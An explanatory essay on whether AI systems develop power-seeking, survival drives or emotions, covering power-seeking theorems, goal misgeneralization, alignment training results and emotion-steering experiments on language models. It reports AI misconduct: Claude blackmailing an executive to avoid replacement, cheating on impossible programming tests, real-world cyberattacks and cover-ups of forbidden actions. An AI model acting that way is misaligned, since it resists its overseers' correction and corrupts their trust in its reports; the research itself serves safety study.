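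Turner and colleagues proved this for a much wider class of cases. Suppose two choices lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with only the labels changed. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later showed that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the rearrangements in a case like the harbor example. The paper suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

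This result is about agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are seldom like that, and that designers try to pick good reward functions. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others. They only conjecture that perfect agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

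In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad raises other objections. He shows that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If ten such states replaced "off" in the harbor example, alongside the three harbors, one of the ten would have the highest reward in 10 out of every 13 rearrangements, so most reward functions would favor going to Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one state and in another, but that means no longer counting outcomes, which is how the theorem made shutdown look unlikely.

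Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual aims by counting possible ones. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values is a simple rearrangement, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to end up with the reverse preference. Listing more crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, a machine's aims depend on its training, which doesn't assign rewards at random.

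He distinguishes between an aim being useful and an agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that machines will disempower humanity, one would have to show that they care too little about anything that would restrain them.

This is a good reply to anyone who predicts catastrophe from the theorem alone. It gives less support to Zador and LeCun's original argument, because Thorstad's restraint comes from his other values, not from a lack of interest in money. A machine can have a reason to seek power without having evolved, and whether it acts on that reason depends on its other aims.

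#### Where the two sides stand now

Both positions still have defenders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a version of Russell's argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. Language models have sometimes resisted human control in tests, though the same article suggests that the researchers' instructions gave them the motive. Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, maintains that a machine's drive to survive is science fiction.

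Bengio has moved closer to Russell's view, and Thorstad lists both, along with Hinton, among the field's pioneers who have expressed significant concern about existential risk. LeCun was still arguing in 2025 that designers could build guardrails into a machine's objectives. In 2019 he told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for one, but this is now out of date. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, when it directed its own subagents, is a clear counterexample.

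*The Selfish Machine* questions another of LeCun's premises, that AI escapes natural selection. Developers prefer models that people like, which is a kind of selection. But it resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves, and it may favor obedience over a drive to survive.

### Aims that training instills by accident

A machine can learn the wrong aim even when its reward function is exactly what the designers intended, so putting the right terms into its objective, as LeCun wanted to do, may not be enough to control it. The classic demonstration used neural networks much smaller and simpler than today's language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin.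 The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right.

After the agent became good at reaching the coin, the researchers put coins in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, because during training that worked just as well as going to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

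Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. An agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but the aim its designers intended does not. Under their formal definition, the agent must get little of the intended reward, and its behavior must be easier to explain as the pursuit of some other reward than as the output of a mechanism without a goal. The second condition rules out failures that don't involve a new aim, such as an agent just bumping into walls.

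The agent was not completely indifferent to coins, since Langosco and colleagues found that it missed them less often than an agent that couldn't see them would have. The difference may be small, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Even that gap could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters.

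More varied training largely fixes the problem. In the original experiment, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on LeCun's reply about the coffee. An agent in a maze got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. It had learned to treat collecting keys as something like a final aim, though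 its designers saw it only as a step towards opening chests. LeCun assumed that a robot would stop protecting itself once it had delivered the coffee, because its survival no longer served a purpose, but this agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful.

Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution, which favored reproduction and produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. If that history gave people aims of their own, a similar one could presumably do the same for a machine, at least in the sense of giving it something it steadily pursues.

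#### Does this happen to language models?

Thorstad doubts that goal misgeneralization on this scale would occur in language models, which learn from text about nearly everything. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests. It replied that this would be inefficient, since the points came from the chests. It also rejected a suggestion to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research.

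His examples show that the model understood what people wanted. They are weaker evidence of what it would do, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when carrying out a task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a difference in Claude 4, a model family Anthropic released in 2025. The models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas that required them to act on their own.

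The researchers trace most of this to a gap in the training. Nearly all of the examples meant to teach Claude 4 good behavior were chats in which it had no tools to use, much as the CoinRun agent's coins were all on the right. In other settings, Claude 4 seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction, about how an AI would act. A remedy similar to the one for CoinRun helped. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training examples, the models improved faster on the dilemmas, even though none of the examples required a tool.

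Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the same examples can teach different aims. They trained two models on different documents about how an AI model should behave, then gave both identical training in good behavior. The models ended up with different values. As in CoinRun, the examples alone did not determine which aim a model learned, because they were consistent with more than one.

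*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other systems have also caused problems outside the laboratory, carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, thinks that explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A model might do something forbidden because it has acquired a lasting aim or because it misjudged one task. So there is good evidence that training produces unwanted behavior, but less evidence that it gives language models stable final aims that are unwanted.

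### Are trained aims as stable as evolved drives?

LeCun expected machines to be much easier to control than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. This is true of a reward function, which is a piece of code. The values of a language model are harder to change, because they depend on what the network has learned from many examples. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of changing them, using an average of three tests in which the model faced a fictional dilemma. These are their results for Claude Sonnet 4:

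| Added training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behavior | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior and better reasons for it | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, though the advice had about a twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the tests. It also did better on a separate, broader assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior on other measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had that training, hardly misbehaved in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues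 conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right, not just which action to take.

They also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. This reduced one kind of misbehavior from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning. But that further training also aimed to make the model harmless, so the experiment shows only that good values can survive training that pushes in the same direction. A harder test would be to reward the model for months for winning at something, and then check whether its good values remained.

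Seven months later, Lindsey was gloomier. He wrote that alignment training (training in good values and behavior) often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly, and their better methods were the exception. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from 2025, and warned that the methods might become less effective as models became more capable. Lindsey was writing about Anthropic's experience with newer models, which do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so it is harder to tell what they have learned. Evan Hubinger, who worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, had similarly written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current language models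 were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Evolved drives don't always carry over well to new conditions either. A taste for sweet food helped people who lived on fruit and roots, but it does harm where sugar is cheap. The taste persists, though, and someone who moves to another country and changes her name still gets hungry. By contrast, in Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

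The difference may arise partly because an animal keeps its reward function for life. If the usual path to the water stops working for the agent on the grid, thirst still reduces its reward by 0.04 a step, so it has to find another path. A language model usually gets no reward after training and has to rely on what it learned. If it learned only to behave well in chats, it has nothing to correct it when it begins an unfamiliar task. This may be why it helps to teach the model reasons, which it can use to work out what to do in situations its training didn't cover.

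## Whether language models take on human motives from text

The learners in the previous section got their motives from rewards. A language model could also get motives from the human writing it first learns to predict. When it later acts as an assistant, it may draw on what it learned about how people behave to make decisions. It could then show fear, pride or caution without having evolved them.

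Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, suggests that human biases are useful shortcuts recorded in language, so models acquire the biases when they learn the language.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), puts more weight on the differences between animals and language models. Natural selection gave animals strong drives for power, status and reproduction, quick reactions such as fear and anger, and a large capacity for understanding friends and enemies. A language model starts as an imitator of human text. Training on tasks then teaches it to guess what will score well, and tests on users favor whatever they upvote. In an interview quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" because they train models by imitation, not evolution.

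The two views overlap, since Karpathy agrees that models remain tied to animal minds through the human writing they are trained on. It is still unclear how much of the human pattern survives later training. Models should make human mistakes if imitation dominates and calculate if training on tasks does, and experiments have found both behaviors.

### Payne's test of prospect theory

Prospect theory predicts that people gamble more when they are losing. To test whether language models do the same, Payne had them choose among a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. Each option is worth half a point on average, so an agent that cared only about the average would have no preference.

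He wrote every situation in two versions, one about an opportunity and one about a threat. In the border dispute, for example, the leader of State A either has a chance to extend control over a disputed region or faces the permanent loss of land that rightfully belongs to State A. Five models answered each version 25 times: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2. His measure of framing was

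framing effect = average score in the loss version − average score in the gain version

It can run from −2 to +2, and a positive number is what prospect theory predicts. These are the results, with the average taken over the five models:

| Situation | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 | +1.84 | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.43 |
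| Naval crisis over islands | +0.23 | +0.44 | +0.32 |
| Border dispute, in French | −0.16 | +0.45 | +0.19 |
| Company merger | −0.24 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| Trade route | −0.36 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Career change | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.51 |

In the English border dispute, the models chose to match the enemy's forces in 75% of the loss runs and 32% of the gain runs, and otherwise negotiated. They picked all-out escalation once in more than 700 decisions about the three English-language crises, but 12 times in about 245 decisions when the border dispute was in French. With so few runs of each version, some of the differences could be chance. The effect was statistically significant for four of the five models in the English border dispute and for three in the naval crisis.

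Payne writes in his summary that military situations produced far larger effects than civilian ones. This is true only without the championship game, which had the largest effect of all. The game is also a poor test of framing, because the facts differ between its two versions. In the gain version the score is level with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who is 15 points behind will lose if he plays safe, so he has good reason to gamble regardless of how he feels about losses.

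The military versions have a milder form of the same problem. In one loss version, o3 calculated that the three options were equal, then chose to match the enemy's forces because negotiating would reward the incursion and invite more. In a gain version, it made the same calculation but chose to negotiate, partly to look responsible to other countries in the region. Payne thinks the wording overrode the mathematics, but the calculation favored no option. o3's argument about deterrence also resembles the one McNaughton made about American reputation in 1965, and an agent could make it without any special dislike of losses. Payne may still be right, since a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, but the experiment can't separate a bias from a strategic judgment.

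Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, without a story. In 396 of 400 runs, the output expressed indifference between the options. When he required a choice, the models picked the certain option in all 399 usable runs, for both gains and losses. He concludes that the bias is embedded in language. However, removing the story also removes anything worth losing, and people might not care much about abstract points either.

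The variation between situations is harder to explain as memorization. When a career was in danger, the models became more cautious and chose the guaranteed job 87% of the time. A worried professional might do the same, and a friend might advise it. If the models had simply memorized the rule that people gamble when they are losing, they would have gambled more in every loss version. They seem to have learned how people respond to particular kinds of trouble, as one would expect if they learned it from stories and advice.

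### What is left of the 2018 prediction

Payne predicted in 2018 that AI would favor attack, partly because he assumed that machines lack loss aversion. His later results cast doubt on that assumption for language models that are given a written description of a crisis. The models resisted more often when a briefing said that an enemy had taken the country's own land. Both governments in a dispute may believe that the land is theirs, so two copies of the same model, each briefed by its own side, could both take the riskier course.

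But Payne measured willingness to gamble, which is not the same as loss aversion. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured loss aversion itself in Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They offered it a series of gambles with an even chance of winning G dollars or losing L dollars, and fitted its answers to

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G·G + β_L·L)

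Here σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The ratio λ = −β_L/β_G is the number of dollars of possible gain that make up for each dollar of possible loss. If λ is 2, an extra $20 of possible gain offsets an extra $10 of possible loss in the model's choices. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B showed little sign of loss aversion.

Tak and colleagues also asked the model to name prices for buying and selling the same objects. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. The model instead set its selling prices below its buying prices. They suggest that training in helpfulness may have taught it to offer fair prices rather than prices that favored it. If so, later training overrode the human pattern, which Karpathy's account allows.

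The premise of the 2018 prediction seems to hold for a small model trading in dollars, but is doubtful for larger models that read about an invasion. The models and the tasks both differ, so it is unclear which matters more. If the wording of the task matters more, the official who writes the briefing will have some control over how much risk the machine accepts.

### Hardship stories and credit scores

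*The Paradox of Robustness* (January 2026) seems to contradict Payne. Chun and Elkins tested whether emotional stories would change the decisions of eight models in health care, finance and education. In one case, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage but has a credit score of 672, and the rules require 680, so the correct answer is no. One version adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and danger. Another adds an irrelevant passage of about the same length about, for example, a botanical garden. Another raises the score to 700, which should change the answer to yes.

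Chun and Elkins measured the effect of the stories with Cohen's h, a standard way of comparing two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Earlier studies of people found effect sizes (Cohen's h) from 0.3 to 0.8, where 0.3 is about the size of a rise in approvals from 50% to 65%. The models' effect size was 0.003, which is a change of less than 0.2 percentage points near 50%. The models responded correctly to 82% of the changes in the relevant facts, so they weren't just ignoring the input.

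The stories still had a negligible effect when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to disregard them. When they put the story among the facts of the case, approvals shifted by a statistically insignificant 2.3%. But seven of the eight models complied when the text simply told them to approve regardless. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from other experiments, some of them on jurors.

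The results are compatible with Payne's because the tasks are different. A lending rule gives one correct answer, and a sad story does not change it. Payne made his options equal on purpose, so even a slight influence could change the choice. One could look for the boundary between the two cases by making his options unequal. If negotiation brought 0.8 points for certain while the gambles still averaged 0.5, a model that gambled in the loss version would be giving up 0.3 points on average because of its bias. Decisions about war seldom come with a threshold like a minimum credit score, so Payne's setting is probably closer to strategy.

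### Fear by instruction and fear by steering

Other researchers try to give a model an emotion and then watch what it chooses. The easy way is to put it in the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is afraid. Activation steering works on the model's internal activity instead. As a model reads and writes, each layer of its network holds a long list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. Researchers record h while the model reads texts about fear, compare it with h for other texts, and extract a list of numbers, s, that captures the difference. They then add some of s while the model works on an unrelated problem:

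h(new) = h + α·s

The strength α sets how hard they push.

Tak and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B. The model chose between a certain payment and a gamble, such as $5 for sure or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With no emotion induced, the model nearly always took whichever option was worth more on average. After a prompt about fear it hardly ever gambled, however good the odds, and after a prompt about anger it accepted more gambles that were worth less than the certain payment.

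Steering had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting, but they looked more human. A model steered toward fear became cautious but was still more willing to gamble as the payoff rose. It also required some extra gain before accepting any chance of a loss, so steering could produce part of the loss aversion that the model otherwise lacked. Tak and colleagues think that a prompted model reasons about how a frightened person ought to act, while steering influences the reasoning itself.

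Lin, Du and colleagues give more reason for caution in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026). They steered 23 small models toward six emotions in seven kinds of games, including the prisoner's dilemma and an auction in which bidders keep raising their offers to avoid accepting a loss. They drew the situations from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and from invented workplace scenes. They measured how far each choice moved, as a share of the possible range, and how much of the net movement went in the direction that studies of people would predict.

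The choices moved a lot, but rarely in a human direction. For one version of Qwen2.5, they moved by an average of 38% of the range, with a net shift of 6% in the human direction. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, they moved by an average of 25%, with no net shift in the human direction. In the auction, the game most like an escalating conflict, several models' choices moved slightly in the opposite direction.

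Lin and colleagues also found that steering the models with random patterns changed their choices about as much as steering with emotion patterns did. A large change therefore doesn't show that the added pattern works like an emotion, since almost any disturbance of the same size might have changed the choices as much. The direction of the change is better evidence. Random patterns produced almost no net shift in the direction seen in humans, so the 6% shift for Qwen2.5 probably reflects a small effect of emotion.

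The researchers' fear patterns may not have induced much fear. They steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked the models what emotion they were in. Even at the most effective steering strength, fear became the most likely answer for only 7 of 88 layers, compared with 29 for anger.

### Angry gamblers

Researchers have also given models the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Damasio's patients played badly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a version that gives models and people the same instructions, with treasure chests in place of decks. According to the paper, the models chose well but did not learn as people do.

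Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, added emotion by asking a model to imagine and describe a scene that would make someone angry, anxious, sad or happy, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played. They tested four models, each with three ways of handling experience. In the simplest design, the model saw a list of past results. In another, it could reason briefly before each choice, and in the third, it wrote notes on strategy and carried them forward. All of them learned to prefer the good decks, and the design with notes came closest to the human learning curve.

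On average, the emotions made no significant difference, whereas an earlier study of people had found that a happy mood led to faster gains early in the game. Anger had some effects, but they varied by model. With the simplest design, anger made two Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds, by about 0.85 standard deviations, and made the other two models try more, by 0.33 and 0.56. It also made one of the Qwen models settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, and made OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b settle later. With the notes, an angry GPT-oss-20b that had started badly was slower to switch to better decks, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind in the other models.

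These results are weak support for the idea that models pick up human anger from text. Ho and colleagues compared many combinations with only 18 runs each, so some will differ by chance. The shift of 11 rounds is probably too large to be due to chance, but an effect that reverses from one model to the next can't be a general fact about anger in human writing.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) tries to build a counterpart of Damasio's somatic marker, the bodily warning signal. A small Gemma model reads that travelers on a blue path suffered injuries and delays, while those on a red path arrived safely, and then has to choose a path. This is difficult because the model tends to choose blue anyway, in 65% to 100% of trials depending on the wording. Adding an emotion pattern back into its activity changed its decisions abruptly, but only once the strength reached 0.20. The game involves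 one choice between two described paths, so it tests whether such a signal can overcome a habit but not whether a model needs one to learn.

### Emotion that nobody named

Prompts and steering both impose an emotion from outside. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for an emotion that arises from the task itself. In its game, one player divides 30 points between himself and another player. An observer with ten points can spend up to nine of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, though she gains nothing by it. People often do so, partly out of anger at an unfair division.

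The researchers ran 4,068 simulated players on four older models and compared them with about a thousand people. The players rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt on a scale from −100 to 100, so the prompt never mentioned anger. Three of the models gave more negative ratings after unfair divisions and were more likely to punish when their ratings were low. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.19 for people, and −0.10 for GPT-3.5, the fourth model. The models also punished almost any departure from an equal split, even 16 points to 14, and were less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing.

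To test whether the emotion caused the punishment, Wu and colleagues had some players skip rating how they felt. Both people and models punished less without the rating. The reduction was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. But this experiment changes whether the model reports an emotion, and it may not change the emotion itself. Once a model has written that it feels −80, the most likely continuation is something an upset person would do. The report could therefore increase punishment even if nothing like anger came before it.

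### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion directly in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They averaged its activity over the stories about each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions to get a vector for each one. They also removed patterns common in neutral text.

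The vectors respond to what a situation means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 made the "terrified" vector more active, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual scale, an activity the model had preferred half the time would then win about 77% of its comparisons. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation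 of 0.85 with how strongly that vector had been associated with liked activities beforehand.

That correlation would be hard to explain if any disturbance worked equally well, which was the difficulty with the small models. So would the opposite effects of pushing a vector in opposite directions. In one test, Claude plays an assistant that learns from company emails that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. A push toward "desperate" equal to 5% of the usual size of the activity raised this to 72%. An equal push away from "desperate" reduced it to zero, as did a push toward "calm". In one run pushed toward "desperate", the assistant wrote that a threat was its "only chance to survive". Payne had reasoned in 2016 that machines face no inevitable death, but this model had learned from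 people what it means to fear death.

Steering the model toward desperation also made it cheat more often. On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, it cheated about 5% of the time when steered most strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered most strongly toward it. In one example, the steered model cheated although nothing in its writing looked desperate. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing tests and less active when a trick worked.

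Other emotions had less obvious effects. A little anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the assistant to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, while less nervousness increased it and came with fewer moral reservations, so an engineer could not make a planner safer simply by removing the unpleasant emotions.

The vectors appear to come mostly from text. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after the training that made it an assistant, and found that the pattern of emotional activity was largely the same, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for upsetting ones. The training did shift activity toward brooding and reflective emotions, and away from playful, enthusiastic and spiteful ones. This fits Karpathy's picture of an imitator that other pressures then reshape, and it is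 the best evidence so far that the imitator picks up something of human emotion from text.

### Four explanations

When a model makes the choices a frightened person would make, it may be describing fear, playing a frightened character, or acting on an internal state that affects its choices as fear would. It may also feel afraid. Most of the experiments are consistent with more than one of these explanations.

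A model that only describes emotions can still learn from text how frightened people choose, and answer as they would. This is enough to explain the responses to fear prompts in *Sparks of Rationality*, and probably the punishments in *Outraged AI*. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model predicts, on a scale from −50 to 50, how it will feel if it wins or loses a sum of money, and then chooses between two options. A match between the predictions and the choices wouldn't show that one caused the other, because the model could derive both from what it has learned about people. The steering experiments on Claude are better evidence that a model does more than describe emotions. The researchers changed the model's internal activity but not the wording of the task, and it cheated more, sometimes without writing anything emotional.

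Playing a character is harder to separate from having an internal state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors are used for the user, the assistant and people in stories, with none specific to the assistant. This suggests that the model uses machinery for simulating characters, as Marks and colleagues' theory of personas would predict. But the model does all its work by playing the assistant. If the character's desperation makes it cheat, the model has really cheated, and it matters little to the company that it was playing a character.

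The vectors don't persist the way human emotions do. A person who has had a fright stays jumpy for a while, whatever she does next. Claude's vectors track the emotion relevant to the words it is about to write, and a search for a more lasting signal found nothing convincing. The model can still recover the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant again. A useful test would be to let a model fail repeatedly at one task, move it to an unrelated task with a different character, and see whether it still cheats more. The gambling experiments come closest to this test, since the emotional scene had nothing to do with the cards, and they found no consistent effect. However, they used much smaller models than Claude and induced the emotion with text.

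Claude has internal states that function partly like emotions. They arise from the situation and change what the model does, but they don't seem to last the way a mood does. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this sense of "emotion" to a laptop's "memory", which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering.

None of these experiments can show whether a model feels anything, because a system with feelings and one without them could make the same choices. Asking the model doesn't help much either. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how it felt that Anthropic might stop running it. Before its training as an assistant, it answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. Afterward, it wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The later training may have given the model a feeling to report, or it may only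 have taught the model to write as if it had one.

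## Whether strategy needs emotion

Even if language models have picked up something like fear and anger from human writing, a strategist may not need either. Payne treats such emotions as part of strategy. Many scholars of international relations think instead that rivals arm, threaten and fight because of their situation, and that calm leaders would do much the same.

### Why calm leaders might go to war

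War is puzzling for anyone who thinks that leaders calculate, because it destroys things that the two sides could have kept. The political scientist James Fearon built a model around this puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that have to divide $100. If they can't agree they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. To each side, war is worth

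0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

Any split that gives both states more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so there is plenty of room for a deal.

More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the disputed good. A does better by fighting if a deal gives it less than p − c_A, and B does better by fighting if the deal gives A more than p + c_B. Both prefer any deal between those points to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It always exists if fighting is costly, the two sides agree on the odds, neither likes gambling, and they can divide the good as finely as they like.

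Fearon gives two main reasons why calm leaders might still fail to reach a deal. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A can't tell whether a war would cost B $20 or $45. B would settle for $30 if its costs are low and for $5 if they are high, but it will claim to need $30 either way, so A learns nothing by asking. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's costs are high, it can expect this much from demanding $95:

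0.8 × $95 + 0.2 × $30 = $82

A could get $70 for certain by demanding that amount. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a one-in-five chance of war, and neither side has miscalculated.

The other reason is that a state may be unable to make a promise its rival can rely on. In a simple example, A and B must divide $100 in each of three years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. They are equally strong now, but from next year A would win 90% of the time. Fighting now is worth $130 to B (half of $300, minus the $20 cost of war). An even split every year would give each side $150, so both would prefer it to war. But next year a war will be worth nothing to B (10% of $200, minus $20), so A will be able to take everything without a fight. The most B can count on from peace is this year's $100, so it attacks. Fearon argues that preventive wars come from this inability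 to make a binding promise, and that a shift in power alone would not cause them.

He is less convinced that states fight because they can't divide what they want. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody considered having the candidates alternate. But states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to make up the difference. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war.

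None of this requires emotion, though Fearon accepts that emotion can cause wars too. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed war on both sides' overconfidence, which he put down to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". If each state is certain it will win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Two machines without such moods should agree about the odds if they have the same data. But their governments would have good reason to hide data from each other, so the machines could still end up at war.

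### Security without fear

Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, drew attention to anarchy, which in international relations means the lack of any authority above states that could enforce the law. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he assumed that states seek to survive, since a state has to exist to achieve anything else. Under anarchy, any state that wants to survive therefore has to be concerned with security, whatever its other aims and whoever governs it. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbor becomes less safe and may arm in response. This problem, called the security dilemma, could arise between two computers as easily as between two human rulers.

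Waltz's argument closely resembles the one Omohundro and Bostrom later made about machines, since both treat survival as useful for almost any other aim. Fearon objects that anarchy explains why states can fight but not why they do, because a state that nobody restrains still has a reason to avoid the losses of war.

Both theories assume that states already want something. Fearon's two states want as much of the $100 as they can get. The costs in his model also depend on how much a state values the prize, so c_A is large if A sees little to gain, even if a war would do little damage. A historian who used the model to explain the Franco-Prussian War would have to learn from other sources how much each government cared about the Spanish throne. Waltz also assumes that states want to survive. Neither man set out to explain where aims come from, so this isn't a fault in either theory. But it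 means a machine with an aim could do a great deal of strategy without feeling anything, though the origin of its aim would still need explaining.

### Anger as a guarantee

A stronger case for emotion comes from the study of threats. The strategist Thomas Schelling noticed people can gain by limiting their own freedom. A general who burns the bridges behind his army convinces the enemy that he won't retreat, and the enemy may retreat instead. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason*, suggested that emotions can limit people's freedom in the same way. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that Frank thinks anger makes people punish someone who cheats them, even when they wouldn't bother if they calculated dispassionately.

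Frank began his book with a massacre in a feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. Prospect describes the killing as irrational and self-defeating, because it led to revenge on the killers. Frank argues that a disposition can benefit people even if some of the acts it leads to do not. For example, a family known to be vengeful may seldom have to take revenge.

In a two-stage game, for example, a defender holds an island worth 100, and a challenger decides whether to seize it. If he does, the defender decides whether to retaliate. Retaliating won't get the island back, and it costs the defender 30 and does 150 worth of damage to the challenger. An angry defender also gets satisfaction worth 50 from retaliating.

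| What happens | Challenger | Calm defender | Angry defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack without retaliation | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack with retaliation | −50 | −30 | +20 |

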